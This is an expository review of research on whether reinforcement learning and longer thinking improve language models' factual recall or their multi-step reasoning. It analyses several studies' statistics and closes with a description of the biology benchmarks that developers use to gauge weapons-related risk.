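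Part of the improvement wasn't specific to recall. The trained model's MATH score rose from 80.9% to 83.9%, although its training included no mathematics. In log-odds, this gain is similar to its gain on Natural Questions (both about 0.2). The MATH gain disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking.

The chains of thought hardly changed. On TriviaQA they grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the trained model often named the right answer sooner. When asked to name Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model concluded that there had never been one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell almost immediately. If recall can improve without visibly better reasoning, training might improve recall without any reasoning at all.

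### Rewarding recall without thinking

*Beyond Reasoning* tested how reinforcement learning affects recall. The researchers told three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single name or phrase, and gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A larger model judged correctness, so a right answer in different words still earned the reward. Training used 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA (which includes many obscure people and things) and 2,000 from SimpleQA. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so memorised training answers can't explain the gains.

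| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gain on the first three tests averages 10 points. Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters gained about 15 points on Natural Questions. Training on one of these three tests also raised scores on the other two. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained model added very little, and prompting it to think step by step added less than training. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers did much worse than reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but produced most of the same gain on PopQA.

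The true gains in recall are probably smaller than the table suggests. To test the judge, the researchers had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the answers from before training and 64 from after, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected more right ones before training, probably because the untrained models phrased them less clearly. The improvement in this sample was 8 points when people graded the answers and 14 when the judge did. The sample is too small to use for correcting the table's figures, but clearer answers could account for a fair part of the reported gain.

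To find out what training had changed, the researchers drew 128 answers to each question from the untrained model. Training fixed about 52% of the Natural Questions items that this model got wrong on its main attempt but answered correctly in 9 to 16 of the samples. It fixed only 6% to 13% of those that the model never answered correctly in the samples. The trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained ones did in 16 or 32, but most of this advantage was gone by 256 attempts. The researchers conclude that training makes the model more likely to give right answers it already gave occasionally, and adds no new facts.

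The evidence concerns the models' answers, not their internal workings. Because the test facts were absent from training, the models must have learned something general about choosing an answer, but the experiments don't identify what.

The most useful training questions were those the untrained model never got right in 128 tries. They made up about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right. A question provides no training signal when every attempt is wrong, but the model can still get some of these questions right during training. For example, a right answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 53% chance of never appearing in 128 tries, and an 18% chance of appearing at least once in the 40 attempts that training makes at each question. When it does appear, it is strongly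 reinforced, because a single right answer in a group of five scores +2, compared with +0.5 for each right answer when four of the five are right.

SimpleQA scores changed by less than one point in both experiments. *Beyond Reasoning* attributes this to the models answering correctly too rarely to earn rewards. Small models have probably also stored few of the answers. A frontier model has stored far more obscure facts and might gain more, but neither experiment trained one or used specialist science facts.

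A lack of reward for recall explains some, but probably not all, of the gap between recall and reasoning. Rewarding recall directly produced log-odds gains of 0.6 to 0.7 on Natural Questions and 0.3 to 0.5 on TriviaQA, while the first model in DeepSeek's recipe had a log-odds gain of 2.9 on the AIME mathematics contest. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek trained a far larger model for much longer. A fair test would give one model equal amounts of training on facts and on multi-step problems.

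### Likelier answers or new abilities

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning in mathematics and code only makes a model's existing answers more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that it does. The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt, but the originals overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. If training had taught the models to solve new kinds of problem, they should have stayed ahead however many attempts both got. On Minerva, a problem set that includes much physics, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's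 solutions instead raised the score at every number of attempts.

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest grade-school problems that the untrained model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a checking model also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier mathematics tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The checking model makes mistakes, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution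 and inspected some of its results by hand.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers can teach sound reasoning that nobody grades. Suppose a share p of a model's chains of thought are sound, sound chains lead to the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones do so with probability β. In a large group of attempts, the average score of a sound chain is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

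where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The score is positive whenever α exceeds β, so training makes sound chains more common. If half the chains are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the score is 0.8. If β is 0.8 instead, it is only 0.14.

Wen and colleagues apply this to mathematics, but the formula suggests that the same reward may do much less to make a model's recollections accurate than to make its calculations sound. In a long calculation, an error usually ruins the answer, so β is low. On a fact question, a model can make several false statements and still name the right person, so β may be close to α.

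Problems also have more to gain from reinforcement learning because they take many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at sub-tasks it can already do and combining them. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the problem about once in eight. Training can therefore bring a practically unsolvable problem within reach just by making each step more reliable. Recalling a single fact doesn't involve 20 steps whose improvements multiply, which is a good reason to expect larger gains on reasoning-heavy questions even if training rewards both kinds equally.

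Studies from 2026 still disagree about how this training affects problem solving. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses at high k to problems that the original model solves only occasionally, where training can make the model settle on one approach and abandon rarer ones that work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop could be a single problem, since the percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. Most of this research uses models of at most 32 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the much longer training of frontier models.

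In *Beyond Reasoning*, the trained and untrained models' pass@k scores on factual questions were close by 256 attempts, which supports the view that training makes existing answers more likely. But pass@k is harder to interpret for facts, because lucky guesses raise it and a direct answer contains no reasoning to check. A test of encoding, like the one Calderon and colleagues used, would better show whether the model had stored the fact.

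Turning thinking on seems to do something different from recall training. Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage of thinking often grew as the model was given more attempts, up to 100, whereas the advantage of recall training shrank. Thinking may retrieve answers that a model would almost never give directly, while recall training makes the model more likely to give answers it already gives occasionally. If so, the gains from the two should add together. Ma and Hewitt found slight evidence for this, since the step-by-step prompt still raised their trained model's score on Natural Questions by 1.6 points.

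### When training makes false answers more common

Reasoning training can also make a model less reliable on facts. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reports results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
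| PersonQA | Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3, but accuracy rose too. OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims, both true and false, and that o4-mini knows less because it is smaller. If the percentages are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 only 8%. That 29-point increase in questions answered consists of a 12-point rise in correct answers and a 17-point rise in wrong ones. The models may differ in more than their reasoning training, so we can't tell from the table whether this training caused the change.

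The usual reward encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. A different reward can discourage it. *REIN* (2026) rewarded models for declining when none of their sampled chains of thought had reached the right answer, and also trained them to review their reasoning before answering. A measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average.

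Other evidence suggests that the effect on recall depends on which training stages a model goes through. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Four models trained with both worked examples of reasoning and reinforcement learning gained 0.6 to 4.7 points. Models with only one of these stages mostly lost accuracy, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost facts, because models trained by reinforcement learning alone often repeated themselves or gave a final answer that didn't match their thinking. The gains are also hard to attribute to the combination of stages, because one of the four comparisons only turned thinking on and off in the same model.

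*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models hallucinated much more often on three other tests after reasoning training. Most of the errors in a sample came from incorrect reasoning steps, which again doesn't suggest that the models had lost facts.

DAPO-Qwen-32B comes closest to showing a direct trade-off. Its reasoning on AIME improved in Wen and colleagues' study, but Yao and colleagues found that it scored 5.6 points lower than the original model on TriviaQA and 3.8 lower on SimpleQA. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so they don't provide the matched comparison that Yu and colleagues looked for in their review and didn't find. Yu and colleagues stress that the lack of such a comparison leaves the question open and doesn't show that training is harmless.

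The newest evidence concerns false claims in models' reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. When the final answer is right, the reward reinforces the whole chain of thought, including any false claims.

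The researchers turned the false statements into multiple-choice questions and tested versions of the model saved before and after the relevant update. The models chose their own false statement 4.8 points more often after training had reinforced it. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in the same chain made almost no difference, so checking and backtracking, which are useful in mathematics, don't prevent this side effect. The effect was strongest on hard questions, where the few chains that end in a right answer are reinforced most strongly. Hard questions were also the best training material in *Beyond Reasoning*, whose models wrote no chain of thought and so had no false intermediate statements to reinforce.

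The multiple-choice questions offered only false options, so they show that a model came to prefer its own false statement to other false ones, but not that it preferred that statement to the truth. When the researchers added "none of the above" as the correct option, the models picked it 7.2 points less often after the update than before. Yet accuracy on new questions rose over two rounds of training, by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on the stories. The same training can therefore improve a model's answers while reinforcing some of the false statements it made while working them out.

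## Experiments that separate facts from steps within a science question

A model needs both facts and steps to answer a science question, but its answer gets a single mark. When reasoning training raises the score, the model may be carrying out the steps better, or it may be recalling a fact it used to miss and following the same steps as before. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by sorting questions into groups, putting the facts in the prompt, and pairing problems that share their steps but not their facts.

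### Sorting medical questions

The simplest method is to label each question as reasoning or knowledge and compare the gains on the two kinds. Thapa and colleagues did this for 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical tests. They trained a classifier on MedXpertQA, a hard medical test whose questions experts had already labeled the same way. It classified about a third of the questions as reasoning-heavy, and its labels differed from the experts' about a fifth of the time.

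The general-purpose models all scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. DeepSeek-R1 got 75.3% of the recall-heavy questions right and 64.3% of the reasoning-heavy ones, and GPT-4o got 73.0% and 58.5%. Most of this gap, which Thapa and colleagues take as a weakness in reasoning, comes from one test, MedXpertQA. It supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the recall-heavy ones, and R1 gets little more than a third of either kind right on that test. Without MedXpertQA, both models do better on the reasoning-heavy questions. R1 scores 79.1% on recall-heavy questions and 83.6% on reasoning-heavy ones, and GPT-4o scores 77.5% and 80.6%.

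The same imbalance affects the gains from training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, after successive changes. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores for each test, excluding MedXpertQA.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall-heavy, all tests | Reasoning-heavy, all tests | Recall-heavy, ten tests | Reasoning-heavy, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 48.4% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
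| Prompted to think step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| Trained on R1's worked solutions | 60.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 68.6% |

The step-by-step prompt and the reinforcement learning raised scores slightly more on recall-heavy questions, while training on R1's solutions raised them more on reasoning-heavy ones. Together, all the changes raised scores on the ten tests by 16.0 points for recall-heavy questions and 17.7 points for reasoning-heavy ones. Labelling errors probably shrink the measured difference, but even if a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, the true difference is only about 3 points.

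One comparison shows a clearer advantage for reasoning-heavy questions. Thapa and colleagues also trained the model on the same medical questions with only the final answers, without R1's solutions. On the ten tests, including the solutions raised scores by 8.5 points on recall-heavy questions and 14.8 on reasoning-heavy ones. But this benefit depended on which solutions were used. With two other training sets, whose solutions were shorter and came from GPT-4o, including them added at most 1.7 points on the same tests, and in one case lowered the reasoning-heavy score by about 1 point.

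The kind of question the model practised on during reinforcement learning made little difference. The model scored 63.6% and 49.0% after practising on hard reasoning-heavy questions, and 62.7% and 48.7% after practising on an equal number of hard recall-heavy questions. However, the two practice sets were not sharply separated, because the recall-heavy set came from hard questions that the classifier gave less than a 75% chance of being reasoning-heavy. Some of those questions may still have been more likely to be reasoning-heavy than recall-heavy.

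Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect when a model had to recover from a wrong answer. The researchers began each response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. In this test, reinforcement learning raised the score of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, by 12.7 points on both recall-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions. Under normal conditions, the gains were only 0.3 points on recall-heavy questions and 2.7 on reasoning-heavy ones. The ability to abandon a wrong idea seems to help as much with facts as with problems.

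*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, again reports gains on both kinds of question. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the facts and the steps in medical chains of thought separately, and finds that reinforcement learning improved both by removing inaccurate or irrelevant facts. This may explain the gains on both kinds of question, since a model that brings up fewer wrong facts should do better on either.

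Sorting questions can't show what improved within a question. In one reasoning-heavy example, a mechanic repairing a plough tractor becomes short of breath, with wheezing and constricted pupils, and the question asks for the best treatment. The solver has to infer pesticide poisoning and then choose the antidote. But a model that doesn't recall that certain pesticides constrict the pupils will probably get the question wrong however well it reasons. If it later gets the question right, it may only have remembered that fact.

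### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues look inside the question with a method they call KRUX, which gives a model the facts and measures how much its score improves:

1. A strong reasoning model, usually R1, answers the question and writes out its chain of thought.
2. R1 then extracts from that chain each general fact, definition or mechanism, leaving out anything specific to the question.
3. The model being tested answers the question with these facts placed before it. It does so five times, with the facts in a different random order each time.

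One question in the slides of Li and colleagues is why an electric motor that runs on a variable frequency also needs a variable voltage. One extracted fact is that such motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. The model still has to connect this ratio to the correct option, which is avoiding magnetic saturation.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions of each that they had fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions in mathematics and science. This fine-tuning is reasoning training by imitation, without reinforcement learning. As a control, each model also received facts extracted from its own chain of thought.

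| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | LAB-Bench, own facts | LAB-Bench, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 30.9% | 41.4% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 40.8% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.3% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 39.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 48.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% |

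With no added facts, Qwen scored 35.3% on GPQA. R1's facts raised this to 47.2%, fine-tuning raised it to 40.8%, and the two together raised it to 54.5%. On LAB-Bench, fine-tuning raised the score only from 32.4% to 33.8%, while R1's facts raised it to 41.4%. For these small models, having the right facts raised scores more on both tests than learning to reason at length.

Li and colleagues summarise these results as improvements of "≥20%" over the ordinary models and "≥10%" over the fine-tuned ones. Both figures are relative gains. R1's facts raised the ordinary models' scores by 8 to 15 percentage points, putting them 4 to 6 points above the best fine-tuned models. This lead over fine-tuned models didn't extend to MMLU-Pro, where the ordinary Llama scored 60.5% with R1's facts and the fine-tuned Llama scored 63.8% without them.

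The table also shows that fine-tuning helped at least as much on GPQA when the models were given R1's list of facts as when they weren't. For Qwen, it added 6.6 points without the list and 7.3 with it, and for Llama, 10.4 and 11.2. If fine-tuning helped only by bringing up the facts on the list, it should have added nothing once the models had them. It must therefore have improved something else, most likely how well the models used the facts.

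On MMLU-Pro, the two overlapped. The benefit of fine-tuning fell from 6.7 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 16.1 to 12.2 for Llama once they had R1's facts. The facts therefore replaced more than half of the benefit in one model and about a quarter in the other, which is what we would expect if some of that benefit came from better retrieval. (Part of the fall could also come from the higher starting score, although Qwen's benefit halves in log-odds too.)

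### What a list of facts gives away

R1's list supplies part of the reasoning as well as the facts, because R1 has already selected the few statements about motors or genes that matter for the question. A student who gets the right five formulas before an exam problem likewise receives help with the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the key facts may make a problem easier even for a model that had already learned them, because they narrow the search.

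Some of the statements go further. One GPQA question describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures is not involved. R1's list includes the statements that R-loops play no direct part in this kind of splicing and that adding a poly-A tail is unrelated to it. Both structures are among the options, so the list narrows the four options to two. In an arithmetic example, one of the "facts" is that converting from a smaller unit to a larger one requires division, which is a step in the solution.

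To check for such leaks, the researchers read the facts from 300 chains of thought and found none that revealed the final answer or referred to a particular option. They also gave models facts extracted from their own reasoning. This hardly changed the models' scores, which shows that the extraction itself adds little. But the second check can't detect hints from R1, because a model's own facts point towards the answer it would have given anyway, while R1's facts point towards R1's answer, which is right more often.

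In a further check, Li and colleagues mixed the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with those for five other questions in the same subject. Across the eight ordinary and fine-tuned models, the average gain fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. The result suggests that about a third of the gain depended on receiving only the relevant facts, although the longer prompt may also have distracted the models. Any hints about the solution were still in the mixture, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the facts are general knowledge and not hints.

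The size of the gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. For Qwen on GPQA, the gain was 13.0 points with R1 as the extractor, 11.7 with Gemini 3 Flash and 8.5 with a Qwen3 model. These gains are best treated as upper limits on how much the models lost by not recalling the facts.

### Training on mathematics alone

A model that benefits from R1's facts may never have stored them, or it may have stored them but failed to recall them. Better recall could solve only the second problem. To separate the two, Li and colleagues used versions of Qwen and Llama they had fine-tuned only on R1's solutions to competition mathematics. This training teaches long chains of thought but no science. It still raised GPQA scores from 35.3% to 39.5% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 36.2% for Llama.

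They then extracted the facts that the mathematics-trained models had used on science questions, and turned them into a multiple-choice quiz. The ordinary models did about as well on the quiz as the trained ones:

| Facts used on | Qwen | Qwen, mathematics-trained | Llama | Llama, mathematics-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 72.3% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.5% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |

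Training on mathematics had therefore taught the models few, if any, of these facts. A multiple-choice quiz is a reasonable test of whether a model has stored a fact. But recognising a fact is easier than producing it, so the ordinary model might not have been able to recall these facts unaided.

In the last step, the ordinary models answered the science questions using facts from the mathematics-trained models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen scored 59.0% with its own facts and 63.7% with those from its mathematics-trained version, which itself scored 66.9%. The facts alone closed about three fifths of the gap, even though the ordinary model already recognised most of them. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to reason had made the model better at recalling relevant knowledge it already had.

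This is the most direct evidence that a gain on science problems can include a gain in retrieval. Three fifths is again an upper limit on retrieval's share of the gain, because the trained model's facts also partly reflect its choice of approach. The remaining two fifths presumably came from better use of the facts.

Mathematics training may partly explain this result. The version of MMLU-Pro used here includes mathematics, physics and engineering, so some of the "facts" that the trained model brought up may have been formulas it had practised using. On SciReas-Pro, the subset of hard questions that models answered better with longer thinking, mathematics-only training raised scores on questions containing numbers from 14.3% to 17.6% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 17.2% for Llama. On the other questions, Qwen rose only from 12.5% to 13.6% and Llama stayed at 13.6%.

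If the training had made all scientific facts easier to retrieve, Qwen should also have improved on the questions without numbers. It got only one more of them right, but with just 88 such questions, the sample is too small to rule out a gain of several points. After training on R1's science solutions instead, Qwen got 23.9% of these questions right, ten more questions than before. That training could have taught it new facts as well as better retrieval.

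### Problems that share their steps

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) did the opposite and kept the steps constant while changing the facts. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. In one pair, the solver has to find the pressure of a gas in the first problem and the acidity of a solution in the second. Both problems require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the given values and calculate, but the two formulas are unrelated.

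The idea is that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, because the steps are the same, while better retrieval may help with only one. The study compares a reasoning version of a model with a standard version, and counts a gain wherever the reasoning version gets a problem right that the standard version gets wrong. Let k₁ be the number of pairs with a gain on the first problem only, k₂ the number with a gain on the second only, and k₁₂ the number with gains on both. The knowledge-dependence ratio is then

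(k₁ + k₂) / (k₁ + k₂ + k₁₂).

Across five comparisons, 69 pairs had a gain, and in 63 of them (91.3%) the gain was on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that reasoning modes work mainly as extended retrieval on short science problems and don't improve the logical procedure.

That conclusion needs to be compared with chance, because gains were so rare that two would seldom land in the same pair even if they fell on problems at random. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replaced the standard model Qwen2.5-72B, 15 of the 144 first problems and 7 of the 144 second problems showed gains. If gains on the first and second problems were unrelated, we would expect 15 × 7 / 144, or about 0.7 pairs, to gain on both. The last column below shows the same calculation for each comparison.

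| Comparison | Gain on one problem | Gain on both | Gains on both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 17 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 63 | 6 | 1.9 |

If gains were scattered at random, about two pairs would show gains on both problems, and the ratio would be about 97%. The study found six such pairs and reported a ratio of 91%. If anything, the data point in the opposite direction from the conclusion, because a gain on one problem made a gain on its partner more likely.

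Six or more double gains would occur only about 1% to 2% of the time if the expected number were 1.9. The six double gains are still weak evidence for better reasoning. The five comparisons use the same 144 pairs, and the two problems in a pair may share their difficulty and answer format as well as their steps. Four of the six also come from a single comparison between two models that differ in size and training.

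A ceiling effect also distorts the ratio, because a model can gain only on a problem it previously got wrong, and the partner of that problem may already have been right. Suppose the standard version gets 60% of problems right, close to GPT-4o-mini's 61.5%, and its errors are spread at random. Then it gets both problems wrong in 16% of pairs and exactly one wrong in 48%. If the reasoning version corrected every error, the ratio would be 48/64, or 75%, so perfect reasoning would appear to be three-quarters dependent on knowledge.

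A better measure would use only the pairs in which the standard version fails both problems, and test whether correcting one makes correcting the other more likely. This can't be calculated from the published counts.

### Failed runs and misread answers

The ratio is meaningful only if there was an overall improvement to explain, and most of the comparisons show little sign of one. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had got wrong with thinking off, but missed 20 it had got right. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Such balanced changes look like ordinary variation between runs, unrelated to knowledge or reasoning.

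The two conditions may have been identical for Gemini. Google offered thinking in that generation through a separate experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Google's descriptions mention no thinking mode for the ordinary version, which Abdaljalil and colleagues used, so the thinking setting probably had no effect. The model scored 91.9% on a set of MMLU science questions in both conditions. If it was in effect compared with itself, its knowledge-dependence ratio of 100% came from random variation.

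About 23% of the 10,926 requests in the three main comparisons over four benchmarks also produced no usable response, mostly because the model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-32B failed on 88 of the 288 ISOSCI problems with thinking on and on 86 with it off. Its reported accuracy of 37% counts these failures as errors, and it rises to 54% on the problems where both runs worked. Leaving out the failures only lowers the ratio for the three main comparisons from 95.3% to 94.4%, so they don't explain why it is high, but the problem with the baseline remains.

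The strangest result is o3-mini's score of 36.8% on ISOSCI, 24.7 points below GPT-4o-mini, an older model without reasoning training. o3-mini also scored only 60.0% on the MMLU science questions, and Abdaljalil and colleagues measured 56.1% on the Diamond subset of GPQA. Li and colleagues found higher scores for o3-mini, with 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU, and 63% to 74% on GPQA. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that o3-mini retrieves knowledge less efficiently, and that which model looks better depends on the benchmark. Only 12 of o3-mini's 288 responses failed, too few to explain the deficit.

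The scoring program may well have misread its answers. The program looks first for the words "Final Answer" in bold type. If it finds neither those words nor a few other patterns, it takes the last number in the response, even for multiple-choice questions. It could therefore mark a correct letter and option wrong if they lacked the expected formatting, most often when the options contain numbers.

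The scores by subject fit this explanation. On the MMLU questions, o3-mini got 84.8% in biology but 51.6% in chemistry and 43.6% in physics, where numerical options are more common. A model trained heavily on calculation should not be that weak in physics. Qwen3-32B shows almost the same pattern. Its GPQA scores of 24% to 30% are close to guessing, although Li and colleagues measured 55.8% for a Qwen3 model a quarter of its size. Runcie and colleagues had the same problem in their chemistry test, where a more forgiving program doubled R1's score.

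Some of the pairs are faulty too. In one pair, the first problem is to find the probability that the average oxygen intake of 47 people lies within a given range, and the second is to find the same probability for the average concentration of 36 salt solutions. Both require the same statistical theorem, so the facts differ only in name. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both problems, but the right answer to the second is about 0.88. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for only one, and its improvement would appear in the ratio as dependent on knowledge.

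Three language models had approved each pair for its logic, independence, difficulty and completeness. They also judged whether the answer seemed right, but that judgement did not affect whether a pair was accepted. Two human experts reviewed a sample and largely agreed with the models' decisions, but on the same four criteria. The number of other wrong answers is unknown, and because only 69 pairs showed any gain, a few errors could matter.

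ISOSCI's design is a good idea, and a version with checked answers, repeated runs and many more pairs could be very informative. But its current 91% figure provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning modes improve retrieval or the steps.

### Retrieval inside multi-step problems

The other two designs provide better evidence, and together they suggest that part of the gain on tests of "reasoning" comes from better retrieval. The medical results show that prompts and training meant to improve reasoning also raise scores on recall-heavy questions, by nearly as much in a small model. The KRUX results show that better retrieval contributes to gains on problems that need several steps. For Qwen, it accounts for up to three fifths of the MMLU-Pro gain from mathematics training.

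This complicates the comparison between recall-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions, because better recall alone can produce a larger gain on the reasoning-heavy ones. Suppose a problem requires five separate facts and the model always carries out the steps correctly. If it recalls each fact 80% of the time, it will solve the problem 33% of the time. If longer thinking raises recall of each fact to 90%, it will solve the problem 59% of the time. Accuracy on a question about any one of the facts would rise only from 80% to 90%. The gain on the problem is larger in both percentage points (26 against 10) and log-odds (1.08 against 0.81), although the model has become no better at reasoning.

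A larger gain in physics than in trivia could therefore come from better steps, better retrieval, or both. Better retrieval probably isn't the whole explanation, because fine-tuning helped just as much on GPQA when the models already had R1's facts. Better retrieval also can't explain why, in experiments by Sprague and colleagues, the model's answers improved when it worked through a given program step by step, since it already had all the information it needed.

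It is unknown how much of the gain in frontier models comes from recalling facts and how much from working through steps. KRUX tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitation. Larger models store far more facts, so a greater share of their failures comes from not recalling facts they have stored. GPT-5, for example, had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but without thinking it failed to recall about a third of them. Retrieval could therefore account for more of the gain in such a model, unless its science problems mostly use familiar facts that it recalls without thinking. Running KRUX on a frontier model with thinking on and off would help settle this, because any advantage that thinking still gave after the model received the facts would come mainly from the steps.

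## Biology tests used to judge weapons risk

AI companies test new models for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological weapon, and most of these tests consist of written biology questions. Some are close to fact quizzes, while in others the model reads about a failed experiment and has to work out what went wrong. If reasoning training and longer thinking helped only with the steps of solving a problem, they should have raised scores on the questions about failed experiments but not on the fact quizzes.

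### From fact quizzes to failed experiments

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) comes closest to testing pure recall. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at a cost of over $200,000. They chose facts that are closely related to hazardous information or part of it, and left out sensitive material so the test could be public. Developers aim for a low score when they use the test to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities.

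Two parts of LAB-Bench require more inference. Each ProtocolQA question presents a published laboratory protocol with a deliberate error, describes the result and lists several possible corrections. CloningScenarios questions describe real projects in which biologists assemble pieces of DNA, and answering them requires understanding how such an experiment runs from plan to result. CloningScenarios probably requires the most reasoning of these tests, although biologists would normally use software for part of the work.

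The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed it, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the same design but covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying.

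Troubleshooting questions are hard to classify because whether they test recall or reasoning depends on what the solver knows. Suppose a protocol gives the wrong incubation temperature and the cells die. A solver who remembers the right temperature will notice the error immediately. A solver who doesn't can list the things that might have killed the cells and rule out those that don't fit the rest of the description. These questions also fit neither definition well. One fact rarely settles them, because several faults can produce the same result, but a solver who has all the relevant facts may need only a short inference.

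Developers also have difficulty classifying these tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists VCT and the pathogen test under knowledge in its overview but gives their results under experimental design.

Much of what these questions test is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down in textbooks. This knowledge may still be in a model's weights. SecureBio suggests that models have learned it by combining remarks scattered across papers, online forums and patents. A "tacit" fact may just be one that is rare in a model's training data, and models most often fail to recall rare facts they have stored.

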